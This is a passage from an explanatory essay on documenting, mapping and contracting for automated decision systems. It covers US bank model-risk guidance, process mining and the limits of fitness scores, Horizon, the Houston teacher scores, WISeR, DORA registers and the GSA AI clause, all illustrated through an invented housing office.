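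The Federal Reserve wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators told banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired (OCC, 2011). An entry would normally include the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the date of its last update, the people responsible and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. They also told banks to log all changes to the code, record why they had selected a model, and analyse the cases in which staff overrode it. The guidance touched on all four kinds of record, but it dealt with models rather than individual decisions, so a bank could have followed it closely and still been unable to trace how one customer came to be refused.

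On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The section on documentation is now two sentences long. It says that adequate documentation helps risk management and continuity, but no longer says that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it from the documentation. The section on validation still describes assessing and documenting a model's main design choices and assumptions. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

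Their stated aim was to let each bank fit its practices to its own risks, which is reasonable, since a small lender with one simple model doesn't need the paperwork of a global bank. The new guidance's scope is harder to defend, because it excludes generative AI, AI agents and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the housing office were a large bank, the guidance would cover its fraud-risk model but not its rules engine or the language model that drafts its letters, even though all three contributed to what happened to the tenant.

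The regulators knew they had left AI out, and in the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents. By October, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions.

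On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Lawyers who have summarised it pick out three points that bear on records:

- Banks should consider keeping records from which someone could reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.
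- Examiners may rate a use of AI partly on whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal purposes, such as the notice a lender sends to a rejected applicant. This comes from Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).
- A single validation may not be enough when a supplier's changes, model updates or new prompts alter how a system behaves, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports.

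The emphasis on reconstructing actions improves on the 2011 guidance because it concerns what a system did in a particular case. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A US bank in late 2026 therefore has non-binding guidance for its statistical models and an examiners' manual for its generative AI and agents, alongside its ordinary legal duties to customers. An organisation that wants a firm standard for its documents can still adopt the sentence from 2011.

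### Does anyone read the documents?

These records may turn into paperwork. Staff may write what will satisfy an auditor, nobody may open the file again, and managers may believe that they understand the system because a document about it exists. The OCC partly acknowledged this risk in 2011, when it observed that documentation takes time and that people who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it. It recommended that banks offer incentives for effective and complete documentation. But completeness is much easier to reward than effectiveness, so such incentives could easily produce longer documents that are no more useful. Even good notes can fail, as they did with Naur's compiler.

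Decision records are worth keeping even though most will never be read. Suppose the housing office refuses 10,000 claims a year and 200 tenants appeal. The office can't know in advance which 200 records it will need, so it has to keep all 10,000. This takes little staff time because the software writes most of each record as it runs.

The objection is serious for manuals, model cards and notes about reasons, since these are supposed to change what people do. Much of the trouble is that the people who write them need them least. One remedy is to have the newest officer write the page about the risk score and an experienced colleague correct it, because the newcomer still knows what is confusing. Another is to put the reason where people will see it. A note about the threshold will help more beside the box where someone types the number than deep in a manual.

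Auditors can help if they check that records are accurate, not just that they exist. The 2011 guidance gave a bank's internal auditors the job of assessing whether the model inventory was accurate as well as complete. In the housing office, an auditor will find the January mistake by comparing the version on the manual's threshold page with the version now running, but not by checking only that the page exists.

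## How can an organisation map its decision processes?

To compare the two versions, an auditor first needs to know that the office has a risk model, that officers act on its score, and that their actions can lead to a refusal. She can learn this from a process map, which describes the steps, branches, systems and people a case passes through. The map also covers claims that nobody has made yet, which decision records cannot do.

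### The layers of a map

The simplest layer is an inventory of every system that makes or influences a decision. The housing office's inventory should list the risk model, the rules engine, the language model and any spreadsheet that a team leader uses to choose which files officers see first. People easily leave out tools like this spreadsheet because nobody bought them as decision systems.

A flow diagram shows the path of a case. Many organisations draw it in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard set of symbols with boxes for tasks, diamonds for points where paths split or join, and lanes that show who does what. The simplest version of the housing office's diagram has four boxes: receive, score, review and decide.

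The rules at each branch need to be recorded separately. A companion standard, DMN (Decision Model and Notation), sets them out in decision tables, where each row is one rule. This table covers the last box in the housing office's diagram.

| Request for evidence | Income below the limit? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or answered within 30 days | Yes | Grant |
| None, or answered within 30 days | No | Refuse |
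| Open for 30 days or less | – | Wait |
| Still open after 30 days | – | Refuse |

The dash means the condition makes no difference. A lawyer who can't read code can see from the last row that the engine refuses some people without considering their income, which a box marked "decide" wouldn't show. She can also check that every possible claim matches exactly one row. Anyone who had compared this table with the letter templates might have caught the wrong reason in the tenant's letter.

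Data lineage is the path of each piece of data from its source to the decision. For the tenant's score, it might run from the city's address register through a monthly transfer to the risk model, and then to the officer's screen. This layer offers some protection against hidden dependencies like the one on late address records. An engineer about to speed up the transfer can look up which systems use the data and warn the people responsible for them, even if nobody knows yet that the delay matters.

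Each layer needs one named keeper and a list of events that force a revision. The following division would suit the housing office.

| Layer | Keeper | Events that should force a revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Head of the benefits service | The office buys, replaces or retires a system, or finds a new use for an old one |
| Flow of a case | Manager of the caseworkers | A procedure or a screen changes, or claims start to take a route that is not on the diagram |
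| Decision tables | The policy officer who answers for the rules, with an engineer | The law or a threshold changes, or a supplier releases a new version of a model whose score appears in a table |
| Data lineage | The engineer who runs the transfers | A source, format or delivery time changes |

The head of the service would have known about the January release, but the policy officer, whose decision table contained the threshold of 60, might never have heard of it. Each entry in the inventory should therefore list the decision tables that use the system's output, so that whoever records a new release can see whom to tell.

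### Finding the real flow

People draw flow diagrams from memory or from the manual, so they tend to draw the process as it ought to be. Process mining reconstructs the actual process from the records that software leaves.

To map its decision processes, an organisation needs an event log. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) defines this as a set of cases, each with its own events in order, where every event belongs to a named activity. The five lines in the tenant's file are not yet an event log because they don't show which events belong to the same case. Someone has to join them by case first, and a wrong join will produce a wrong map.

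Software then counts how often each step directly follows another and draws a graph with a number on every arrow. For 100 imaginary claims, the arrows might be these:

| From | To | Claims | On the official map? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive | Score | 100 | Yes |
| Score | Review | 85 | Yes |
| Review | Decide | 85 | Yes |
| Score | Decide | 15 | No |

The last stage, called conformance checking, is to compare the graph with the official diagram. Here the comparison shows that fifteen claims went straight from the risk score to the rules engine without an officer looking at them.

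The graph doesn't show why this happened. Perhaps the engine picks up any claim that nobody has opened within ten days. Berti and van der Aalst add a root cause analysis to the comparison. In the housing office, it might show that all 15 claims came in on paper, but someone would still have to ask the post room staff for the reason.

### How a score of 0.97 can hide 15 missing reviews

Nobody can check every arrow by eye when a process has dozens of steps and thousands of cases, so analysts often summarise the comparison in a single number called fitness. Token-based replay used to be the standard way to calculate it.

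The analyst first turns the official map into a Petri net, a diagram in which steps pass tokens along like counters on a board. One token starts in front of "receive". Each step consumes the token in front of it and produces another behind it, and the replay consumes the last token when the case ends. The software takes every claim through this diagram in the order of its log. If a claim reaches a step with no token in front of it, the software inserts one and counts it as missing. Tokens left on the board at the end count as remaining. The fitness of the whole log is

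½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced)

where each term is a total over all the cases.

A claim that follows the housing office's map produces five tokens, one at the start and one from each of the four steps, and consumes five. A claim that skips review produces four and consumes four. One token is missing, because "decide" had nothing in front of it, and one remains, because nobody picked up the token that "score" had left for the reviewer. For 100 claims, the number of tokens produced is 85 × 5 + 15 × 4 = 485, and the number consumed is the same. Fifteen are missing and 15 remain, so the fitness is

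½(1 − 15/485) + ½(1 − 15/485) = 1 − 15/485 ≈ 0.97

Fifteen per cent of the claimants had no human review, but a manager who sees 0.97 may well conclude that 97% of claims went as they should.

The fitness score is high because it is calculated from tokens rather than people. Each of the 15 faulty claims missed only one step, and the steps that went to plan keep the score up. If officers stopped reviewing claims altogether, the fitness would still be 0.75. The score also depends on how many steps the map has. With ten steps instead of four, the same 15 omissions would give 0.99, and an office with no reviews at all would score 0.90.

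Worse, a new violation can raise the fitness score. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019) gives an example where a log with one deviating case has a fitness of 0.833. Adding a second, longer case that also deviates raises the fitness to 0.846, because the new case adds many correct tokens along with its error.

Someone can also change the score by editing the map. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows this with one silent step, a step in the diagram that leaves no trace in the log. If the housing office added a silent step that let claims skip the review, the fitness score would rise to 1, even though officers had reviewed no more claims than before.

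Token replay can also score the worst cases too well. When a case departs far from the map, the tokens that the software inserts may allow steps that should have been blocked. Many analysts have moved to alignments, which find the best match between each case and the routes the map allows. Berti and van der Aalst report that alignments are slow on large logs and complex maps, so they improved token replay instead. But alignments don't solve the housing office's problem if the office still averages the results over every step of every claim.

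The office should look at where tokens are missing. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that a missing token marks a required step that the case skipped. The office can therefore count the claims that had no review. If the law requires a review, that count should be zero, and an average should not replace it. Even a count of zero would prove only that an officer opened every file and pressed a button. Unless the log records start and end times, the office can't tell a four-second review from an hour-long one.

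### What flow maps miss

Software can limit what people are able to think about or write down even when a process follows its map perfectly. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) used a program of this kind, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), for disability claims. The SSA began rolling eCAT out nationally in 2009, and every site except the one in Texas had it by May 2011, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General.

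eCAT took an examiner through the five steps that the regulations prescribe for a disability claim. Her answers determined which questions came next. For example, if she entered that the claimant was working, the program asked about the work, and otherwise it took her down another path. At the end it produced a document that explained the decision, which appeal judges and courts could later read.

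Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such a tool can make policy without anyone announcing it. If the screens don't offer a line of reasoning that the law allows, that reasoning never enters the explanation. A court then sees a complete record and has no basis to ask what is missing. His example is version 9.0 of eCAT, which stopped examiners from inadvertently letting Rule 204.00, which covers people who can still do heavy work, determine the result. The agency did this by reconfiguring the software, without changing the regulation.

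The example is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. The SSA's manual has a section on using Rule 204.00 as a framework, in its chapter on the *Medical-Vocational Guidelines*, so the new version may simply have held examiners to written policy. Talbert concedes that a tool US immigration officers use to assess whether to detain people is a stronger case. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and a study he cites estimated that this halved releases. A flow diagram of either process would have had the same boxes before and after the change.

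eCAT also had real benefits. In *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the Inspector General reported that users found it hard to miss a step and that it helped to train new examiners. Staff who handled appeals found the reasoning easier to follow. An internal study at one site had found no significant change in the quality of decisions.

The same evaluation found that some offices in one state agency had received no training from the eCAT team, and that most examiners in those offices decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards. The explanation therefore did not always contain the whole rationale. Process mining could have missed this, because an event log from those offices could have shown every step in the right order, with a fitness of 1, even though the examiner had decided the claim before the first step.

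The housing office could have this problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an officer who asks for payslips must choose a reason from a menu that offers only "score of 60 or above" and "document unreadable". An officer who asked because of an odd gap in the application form will choose the score, since nothing else fits. The decision record will be complete but give the wrong reason, and a later reader will overestimate how much officers rely on the model.

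A map should therefore include dated copies of the screens officials see at each step, showing the options and compulsory fields. Talbert wants agencies to disclose much the same things, including the order of the questions and the conditions that open or close a path, but does not ask for the source code. A box for "other reason" would also help, provided somebody reads what officials type into it. If many officials use the box, the menu is probably wrong.

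Instructions that refer to specific screens go out of date when the screens change. The SSA's manual told examiners which eCAT text box to use for particular points, such as how they had treated a claimant close to an age limit. In June 2019, when the agency was introducing a new system to replace 52 older ones, *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System*, a message to staff, said that the agency would update these passages over time and that examiners could use the equivalent places in the new system until then. When the agency archived the message in September 2024, it noted that eCAT no longer existed. Talbert's article, from May 2026, still describes eCAT as mandatory.

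### How far public inventories have got

Even the first layer of the map is often incomplete, at least in public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with a legal power to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they used automation, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it, and the four that disclosed it were unclear about how they used it.

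An agency can be open about its use of AI and still leave the public uninformed about its automated decisions. One regulator states on its website that it doesn't use AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC found from other sources that the regulator's online portal calculates fees automatically, which is automated decision-making even if no AI is involved.

The OAIC's figures measure whether agencies published information about their automation, not whether they knew what they had automated. The OAIC did not ask agencies whether they automated anything, and it pointed out that having the power to automate is not evidence of using it. Among the ten agencies that disclosed nothing, it found outside evidence of automation at only one. Some of the others may have nothing to disclose. An agency might also keep an excellent internal list that it has never published, or not know what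 automated systems its own departments run.

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) concluded that the algorithms it had examined were not black boxes and that people could analyse them. But it also found that one minister had no information on the quality of an algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. The ministry responsible for the algorithm did not understand it, even if someone else may have.

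A year later the court tested nine algorithms against basic requirements it had drawn up because the government had none of its own. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the six failures exposed the government to risks ranging from poor control over an algorithm's performance to bias and data leaks. The auditors had picked the nine after a risk analysis, so the result isn't an estimate for the Dutch government as a whole.

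The Netherlands also has a public register of algorithms. In a 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch government reported 1,000 entries, up from 675 at the start of that year. Judging how complete the register is requires knowing how many algorithms the government uses. The Court of Audit collected part of this information for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* by asking 70 government organisations what AI they used. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cite the court as finding that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register. If so, the organisations mainly failed to publish their systems in the register, since they could evidently list them when an auditor asked.

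UK public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record covers what a tool does, who is responsible for it and how staff use its output. These records are a good start on an inventory, but each describes only one tool. The housing office could publish accurate records for its risk model, rules engine and language model, and someone who read all three might still not learn how the tools could combine to refuse a tenant.

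An auditor who wants to identify the failure should ask for the internal list, whether or not the organisation has published a list. She can then compare the internal list with what the organisation pays for and what its staff have open on their screens.

### Maps that change the work

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives a reason to distrust mapping itself. Scott, an American political scientist, argued that governments simplify what they govern in order to see it, and then use their power to make reality resemble the simplification. One of his examples is a French tax on doors and windows, which officials could count from outside and used as a measure of a house's size. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, which harmed the health of those who lived in them.

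The housing office could repeat this mistake. Suppose that experienced officers phone claimants in the fourth week to remind them about their payslips. The official map has no box for the call, so a manager who works from the map sees unexplained time and tells the officers to stop. The log then matches the map more closely, but more claims run past day 30. Scott thought that practical knowledge like this is hard to write down as rules, and Naur thought much the same about programmers' knowledge, so a more detailed map would solve only part of the problem.

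Scott's argument has less force against mapping the automated steps. The rules engine already reduces every tenant to a few fields, and it will refuse claims after 30 days whether or not anyone draws a table of its rules. Whoever wrote the software made that simplification, and leaving it unmapped only makes it harder to criticise. Scott was also writing about states that wanted to see their subjects, whereas a map of the benefits office can help a tenant or a court see how the state makes decisions.

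Scott is largely right about the human steps, and the danger lies in using the map as an instruction. If a manager sets a target for fitness, officers will probably meet it, either by dropping useful work or by pressing the buttons in the approved order. It is safer to ask the people who do the work why it departed from the map. Sometimes they will find that 15 people missed a review they were entitled to, or that the map should have included a telephone call.

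## How do contracts and suppliers limit what can be explained?

A process map can show that every claim passes through the risk model, but the housing office can't examine that step if the supplier holds the code and logs and employs the people who understand them. When an organisation buys a system, the supplier's staff develop the knowledge that Naur called the system's theory. The buyer gets a service, a manual and whatever information the contract entitles it to.

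Suppliers also buy from other suppliers. The company that sells the office a letter-writing tool may rent the language model from an AI company, which runs it on a third company's computers. The office has a contract only with the first company, so it usually has no right to demand anything from the other two.

### A contract map for the housing office

A contract map is a table or graph that links each part of a decision system to its supplier, subcontractors and contract terms. This example is invented.

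| Component | Supplier | Subcontractor | Right to logs | Notice of changes | Audit right | Retirement date | Exit plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk model | Analytics firm | Cloud host | Scores only | None | None | Whenever the firm chooses | None |
| Casework screens | Software company | Cloud host | Full | 30 days | Yearly | 2029 | Export of all files |
| Scanning | Mailroom contractor | Staffing agency | Batch lists, for 90 days | None | On site | 2027 | Return of images only |
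| Rules engine | City's IT department | None | Full | Office approves each change | Full | None set | Rules kept as tables |
| Letter-writing model | Software integrator | AI company, cloud host | Letters, and prompts for 30 days | 5 working days | Integrator only | Next March | Move to the successor model |

Two of these rows, starting with the risk model, can make the decision to refuse the tenant impossible to explain. The office can see that she scored 71, but it has no right to know which version of the model produced the score or that the January release raised it. It also can't send an auditor to find out. If the firm deletes version 3, nobody will be able to show that she would have scored 56 under it.

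The second is scanning. Only the contractor's batch list identifies item 46 as the tenant's payslips, and the contractor deletes that list after 90 days. From the middle of June, the office can no longer prove that the payslips arrived the day before it refused her. A list of AI suppliers would probably omit the scanning contractor, because few people would think of a mailroom contract as part of an AI system.

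The letter-writing model has the longest chain of suppliers, but it matters least here. The office keeps the letter, and the rules engine's log shows that the claim failed under rule R14, so the office can explain the refusal without knowing why the model wrote a misleading sentence about income. An office with little time should therefore start with a decision that someone might contest, and check the rows it depends on, rather than start with the most advanced technology.

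### What the Post Office could get from Fujitsu

The most damaging British example is Horizon, the electronic point of sale and accounting system that the Post Office adopted for all its branches (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2019). Fujitsu supplied and ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as money that the sub-postmaster running the branch had lost or stolen. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs could cause such shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

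Fujitsu (2024) told the public inquiry that it held the audit trail and had agreed the trail's contents with the Post Office in a specification attached to the contract. To see a branch's records, the Post Office sent Fujitsu a request known as an ARQ. According to evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the data was extracted in a secure room at Fujitsu's offices in Bracknell. Denham, the manager who gave that evidence, recalled in *First Witness Statement* that only people directly involved in the investigations could enter the room, and he named one of them. He also mentioned a charge based on the number of ARQs, the terms of which he agreed with his counterpart at the Post Office.

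A charge like this means someone must decide whether each check is worth paying for. It gives an investigator who already believes the sub-postmaster is guilty a reason not to request the data. The sub-postmaster, who most needs the data, isn't a party to the contract.

By 2008 some Post Office staff did not know what the contract entitled them to. In an email titled *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*, Simpson (2008) was looking for the contract that covered requests for banking data from the fraud team and another team. He thought it had been in place for at least four years, but he didn't know its reference number and had already asked Fujitsu without success. He also noted that the number of requests was now much higher than before. The main agreement was hard to follow too. Patterson, in *Fourth Corporate Witness Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, described it as a single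 contract that the parties had varied substantially over time. Anyone who wanted to know what the Post Office could demand in a given year had to find the version then in force, just as an auditor must find the right version of a model.

The contract alone can't account for what happened, because it gave the Post Office rights. One version of the agreement, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), contains clauses on audit, documentation and data. Another text from the Inquiry shows that Fujitsu had to supply certain documentation at no additional charge and keep a core set of it up to date.

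An organisation may fail to explain a decision because the facts no longer exist or it has no means of getting them, or because it could get or disclose them and doesn't. The sub-postmasters faced both problems. They could not obtain the full audit trail, and the Post Office, which could request it, did not always do so or pass on what it knew. In its closing submissions on the prosecutions, Fujitsu (2024) listed the Post Office's disclosure failings and failings in the ARQ data as separate topics. Fujitsu had an interest in stressing the Post Office's failings, so its acknowledgement of failings in the data is stronger evidence. Even an organisation that pays for its supplier's data may receive data with faults it can't detect.

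The Post Office also found it hard to leave its supplier, Fujitsu. According to an anonymous source in Computer Weekly, it began work in 2013 on replacing Fujitsu with several suppliers, including IBM, and cancelled the project in 2015. Computer Weekly also reported that in December 2024 the Post Office extended the Horizon contract for another year at a cost of £40 million.

### A formula that the school district could not check

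Houston's school district had even less access as a buyer. It rated teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its formula as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers.

The teachers' union sued, and a federal court in Texas ruled on the evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information available to them. An expert for the union also tried and failed, although he had seen far more of the computer code than any teacher could. The district did not check the scores.

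Correcting a known mistake was nearly as difficult. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. Even a clerical error that everyone agreed on could therefore stand because it was too expensive to correct.

The court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret formula denies people due process, the body should stop using the formula, which can stay secret. This reasoning puts the burden on the public body as the buyer, which can choose a different system.

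The district could not explain the scores because it chose to sign a contract that gave it no way to verify them, and it could have stopped using them at any time. An organisation that accepts such a contract has a weak excuse for being unable to explain the results.

### What the WISeR records show

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a larger experiment in January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), doctors in six states can ask for approval before providing any of 13 services, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

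The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, used its *FOIA Request* (2026) to ask for the contracts and any tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias and explainability. EFF sued in March and had received about 1,800 pages by late October, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

In the first thousand pages, EFF (2026) found that CMS pays the companies for requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial, and that a poor quality score cuts the payment by only 5–10%. Two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours.

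About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software would not be ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was. If it did so, those approvals do not show whether the treatment met Medicare's criteria. A researcher who later used them as examples of good claims, or an engineer who trained a model on them, would be misled unless the record of each approval showed that nobody had assessed the request.

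The records contain much less about the AI itself. EFF writes that little is known about the systems the companies use, so an outsider can't tell how a system's recommendation affects the clinician who signs a denial. Zyter, the company for Arizona, also has a supplier of its own. It uses software infrastructure from the data company Palantir, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*.

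A gap in the published records is weak evidence about what CMS knows. The agency may hold test results that it has not released, and it is still producing documents. It had also noticed problems, since it asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct faults within three months. But even if CMS understands the systems perfectly, secrecy makes their effects harder for outsiders to judge. TechTarget reports research that found that use of the affected services fell by about 20%, but the researchers could not say whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The reasons for individual denials would help answer that question.

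### Laws that require contract maps

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The entry for each contract includes its start and end dates, the notice period, the governing law, where the supplier stores data and which business function depends on the service. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm also records how hard the supplier would be to replace, the date of the last audit and whether an exit plan exists.

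The register ranks each company in the subcontracting chain, starting with the direct supplier at rank 1 and its subcontractor at rank 2. If the housing office were a bank and its letter-writing tool supported a critical function, the integrator would have rank 1, the AI company rank 2 and the cloud host rank 3. Firms need to list only the subcontractors that effectively underpin services for critical or important functions, so the register may not show the full chain for other functions.

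In 2024 the EU's financial supervisors ran a voluntary trial of DORA registers, in which 1,039 firms took part (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2024). Of the registers analysed, 6.5% passed all 116 data checks, and half of the rest failed fewer than five (EBA, 2024). About 53% therefore failed at most four checks, which is a much better result than the 6.5% pass rate suggests, especially since the supervisors had asked only for firms' best efforts. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reports that 86% of the errors concerned missing mandatory information.

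Official reporting began in 2025, and in November of that year the supervisors used data from the registers to designate 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial system. The registers can therefore show supervisors which companies many firms depend on. They are less useful for explaining why one customer was refused. They have no field for the right to logs or to notice of a new model version, so a bank could fill in every field correctly and still have the problem that the housing office had with its risk model.

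US rules for financial contracts are an older precedent. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it was party to roughly 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If a large financial company fails now, the authority that takes over may have only until 5 p.m. on the next business day to decide which of its derivatives to transfer to another firm. The authority can't decide well without knowing who the other party to each contract is and what collateral that party holds.

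The US Treasury therefore adopted *Qualified Financial Contracts Recordkeeping Related to Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2016). Large financial companies within its scope must keep standard electronic records of each position, the other party, the legal agreement and the collateral, and must be able to give them to their regulator within 24 hours. The Treasury based this deadline on when an outsider would need the records. The housing office could likewise base a deadline on the time a tenant has to appeal, and test once a year whether it can trace a refusal through all its suppliers within that time.

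### When a supplier updates or retires a model

AI companies often offer a hosted model under one name that always leads to the newest version and a dated name that leads to a fixed version. Choosing the dated name is called pinning. An office that doesn't pin could send the same claim on Monday and Tuesday and use two different models without changing anything itself.

Old decisions and good records of them stay the same after an update, but nobody can rerun the tenant's score once the old risk model is gone. Even the old version of the letter-writing model might not reproduce the letter, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the office has to save the letter itself.

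Pinning a model version helps only until the provider retires it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. This makes later access possible in principle, but it doesn't oblige the company to run an old model for a customer who wants to check a decision.

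The best time to prepare is while both versions are running. Suppose the housing office runs 500 old claims through versions 3 and 4 of the risk model and finds that 50 claims score 60 or above under version 3, while 90 claims do under version 4. The manager now knows that the threshold has to change. Raising it until only 50 claims reach it would restore the workload but not the old policy. Version 4 raised only the scores of recent movers, so a higher threshold would still catch many of them and would miss some other households that officers used to check. Keeping both sets of scores on file lets the manager, and an auditor five years later, see this.

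### What a buyer can put in the contract

In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, issued a clause for contracts involving large language models, effective 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If the model's provider retires it, the contractor must pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to supply the successor. Supplying a successor keeps the service going but doesn't help anyone check the old model's decisions. Contractors must also report, within seven days, changes that materially worsen bias, safety or performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

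The clause gives more access to records of what a system did. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that where a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents, the contractor must make available a summary of the recorded steps and an administrative audit trail. This need not include the model's internal reasoning, which is sensible because the tenant's case depends on versions and dates.

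When a contract ends, a buyer can lose the records and models it needs to explain past decisions. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of data outputs, so a buyer should not assume that its right to export government data covers them. By default, the contractor must also permanently delete government data and customised model weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but a benefits office that forgot to ask for an exception could lose the model it needs to answer an appeal. The clause would also not cover the housing office's worst row, because the office's risk model isn't a language model.

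The EU's voluntary model clauses for public purchases of AI, first published in 2023, require the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions on request during the contract. This includes identifying the main factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. But appeals and investigations can continue after the contract ends, so a buyer should extend that duty to cover them.

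| Remedy | What it would give the housing office | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned version | No new scores until the office has tested them | Ends when the provider retires the version |
| Notice of changes | Time to compare versions and reset the threshold | Useless if nobody passes the notice to the person who sets the threshold |
| Audit right | A way to check the supplier's account | Often stops at the direct supplier, and the office needs someone competent to use it |
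| Deposit with a third party | The old model, if the supplier fails or withdraws it | An integrator can't deposit a model that it only rents |

A deposit works only if someone can use what is in it. Buyers have long asked software companies to leave source code with a neutral third party, which releases it if the company fails. Naur's compiler shows how hard code can be to modify without the people who understood it, but running an old model is easier than modifying one. The deposit should contain the model, the programs that prepare its inputs, and some test cases with known scores. Someone unfamiliar with the model should try to reproduce those scores before the office relies on the deposit.

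### Why suppliers resist

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse some requests. A competitor could copy a formula, and a fraudster who knew what raises a risk score could avoid doing it. Logs may contain other customers' data. PSC (2026), comments from a trade association for US government contractors, objected that an earlier draft of the GSA clause placed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also asked GSA to make compliance less burdensome.

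Integrators depend on companies much larger than themselves. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) pointed out that the first draft of the clause would have made contractors answerable for AI providers they couldn't realistically compel. GSA has since limited the duties that contractors must pass on to subcontractors that handle government data. Small integrators and their buyers both still face risk. If the integrator can't get a version number from the AI company, the housing office certainly can't, and it should know this before it signs.

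The supplier could give the housing office most of what it lacks without revealing the formula. It could share the version number and release date, rerun the tenant's old data on its own computers, and return only the score. The Houston teachers needed more because they disputed the calculation itself. In their case, an independent expert under a duty of confidence would have been a reasonable compromise if the expert could have reproduced the scores.

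Cost is the better objection, since a supplier has to pay to keep old versions and staff who can run them. The buyer can agree the price in advance. If the office expects 200 appeals a year, it can include 200 reruns in the annual fee, so that no officer has to decide whether a tenant's appeal justifies paying for a rerun.

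## What must be explained to the people affected?

The office relies on its contract to get an explanation from its supplier, while the tenant relies on the law to get one from the office. In the EU, her main right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an automated decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own case. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a dispute about a mobile phone contract.

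### A refusal over €10 a month

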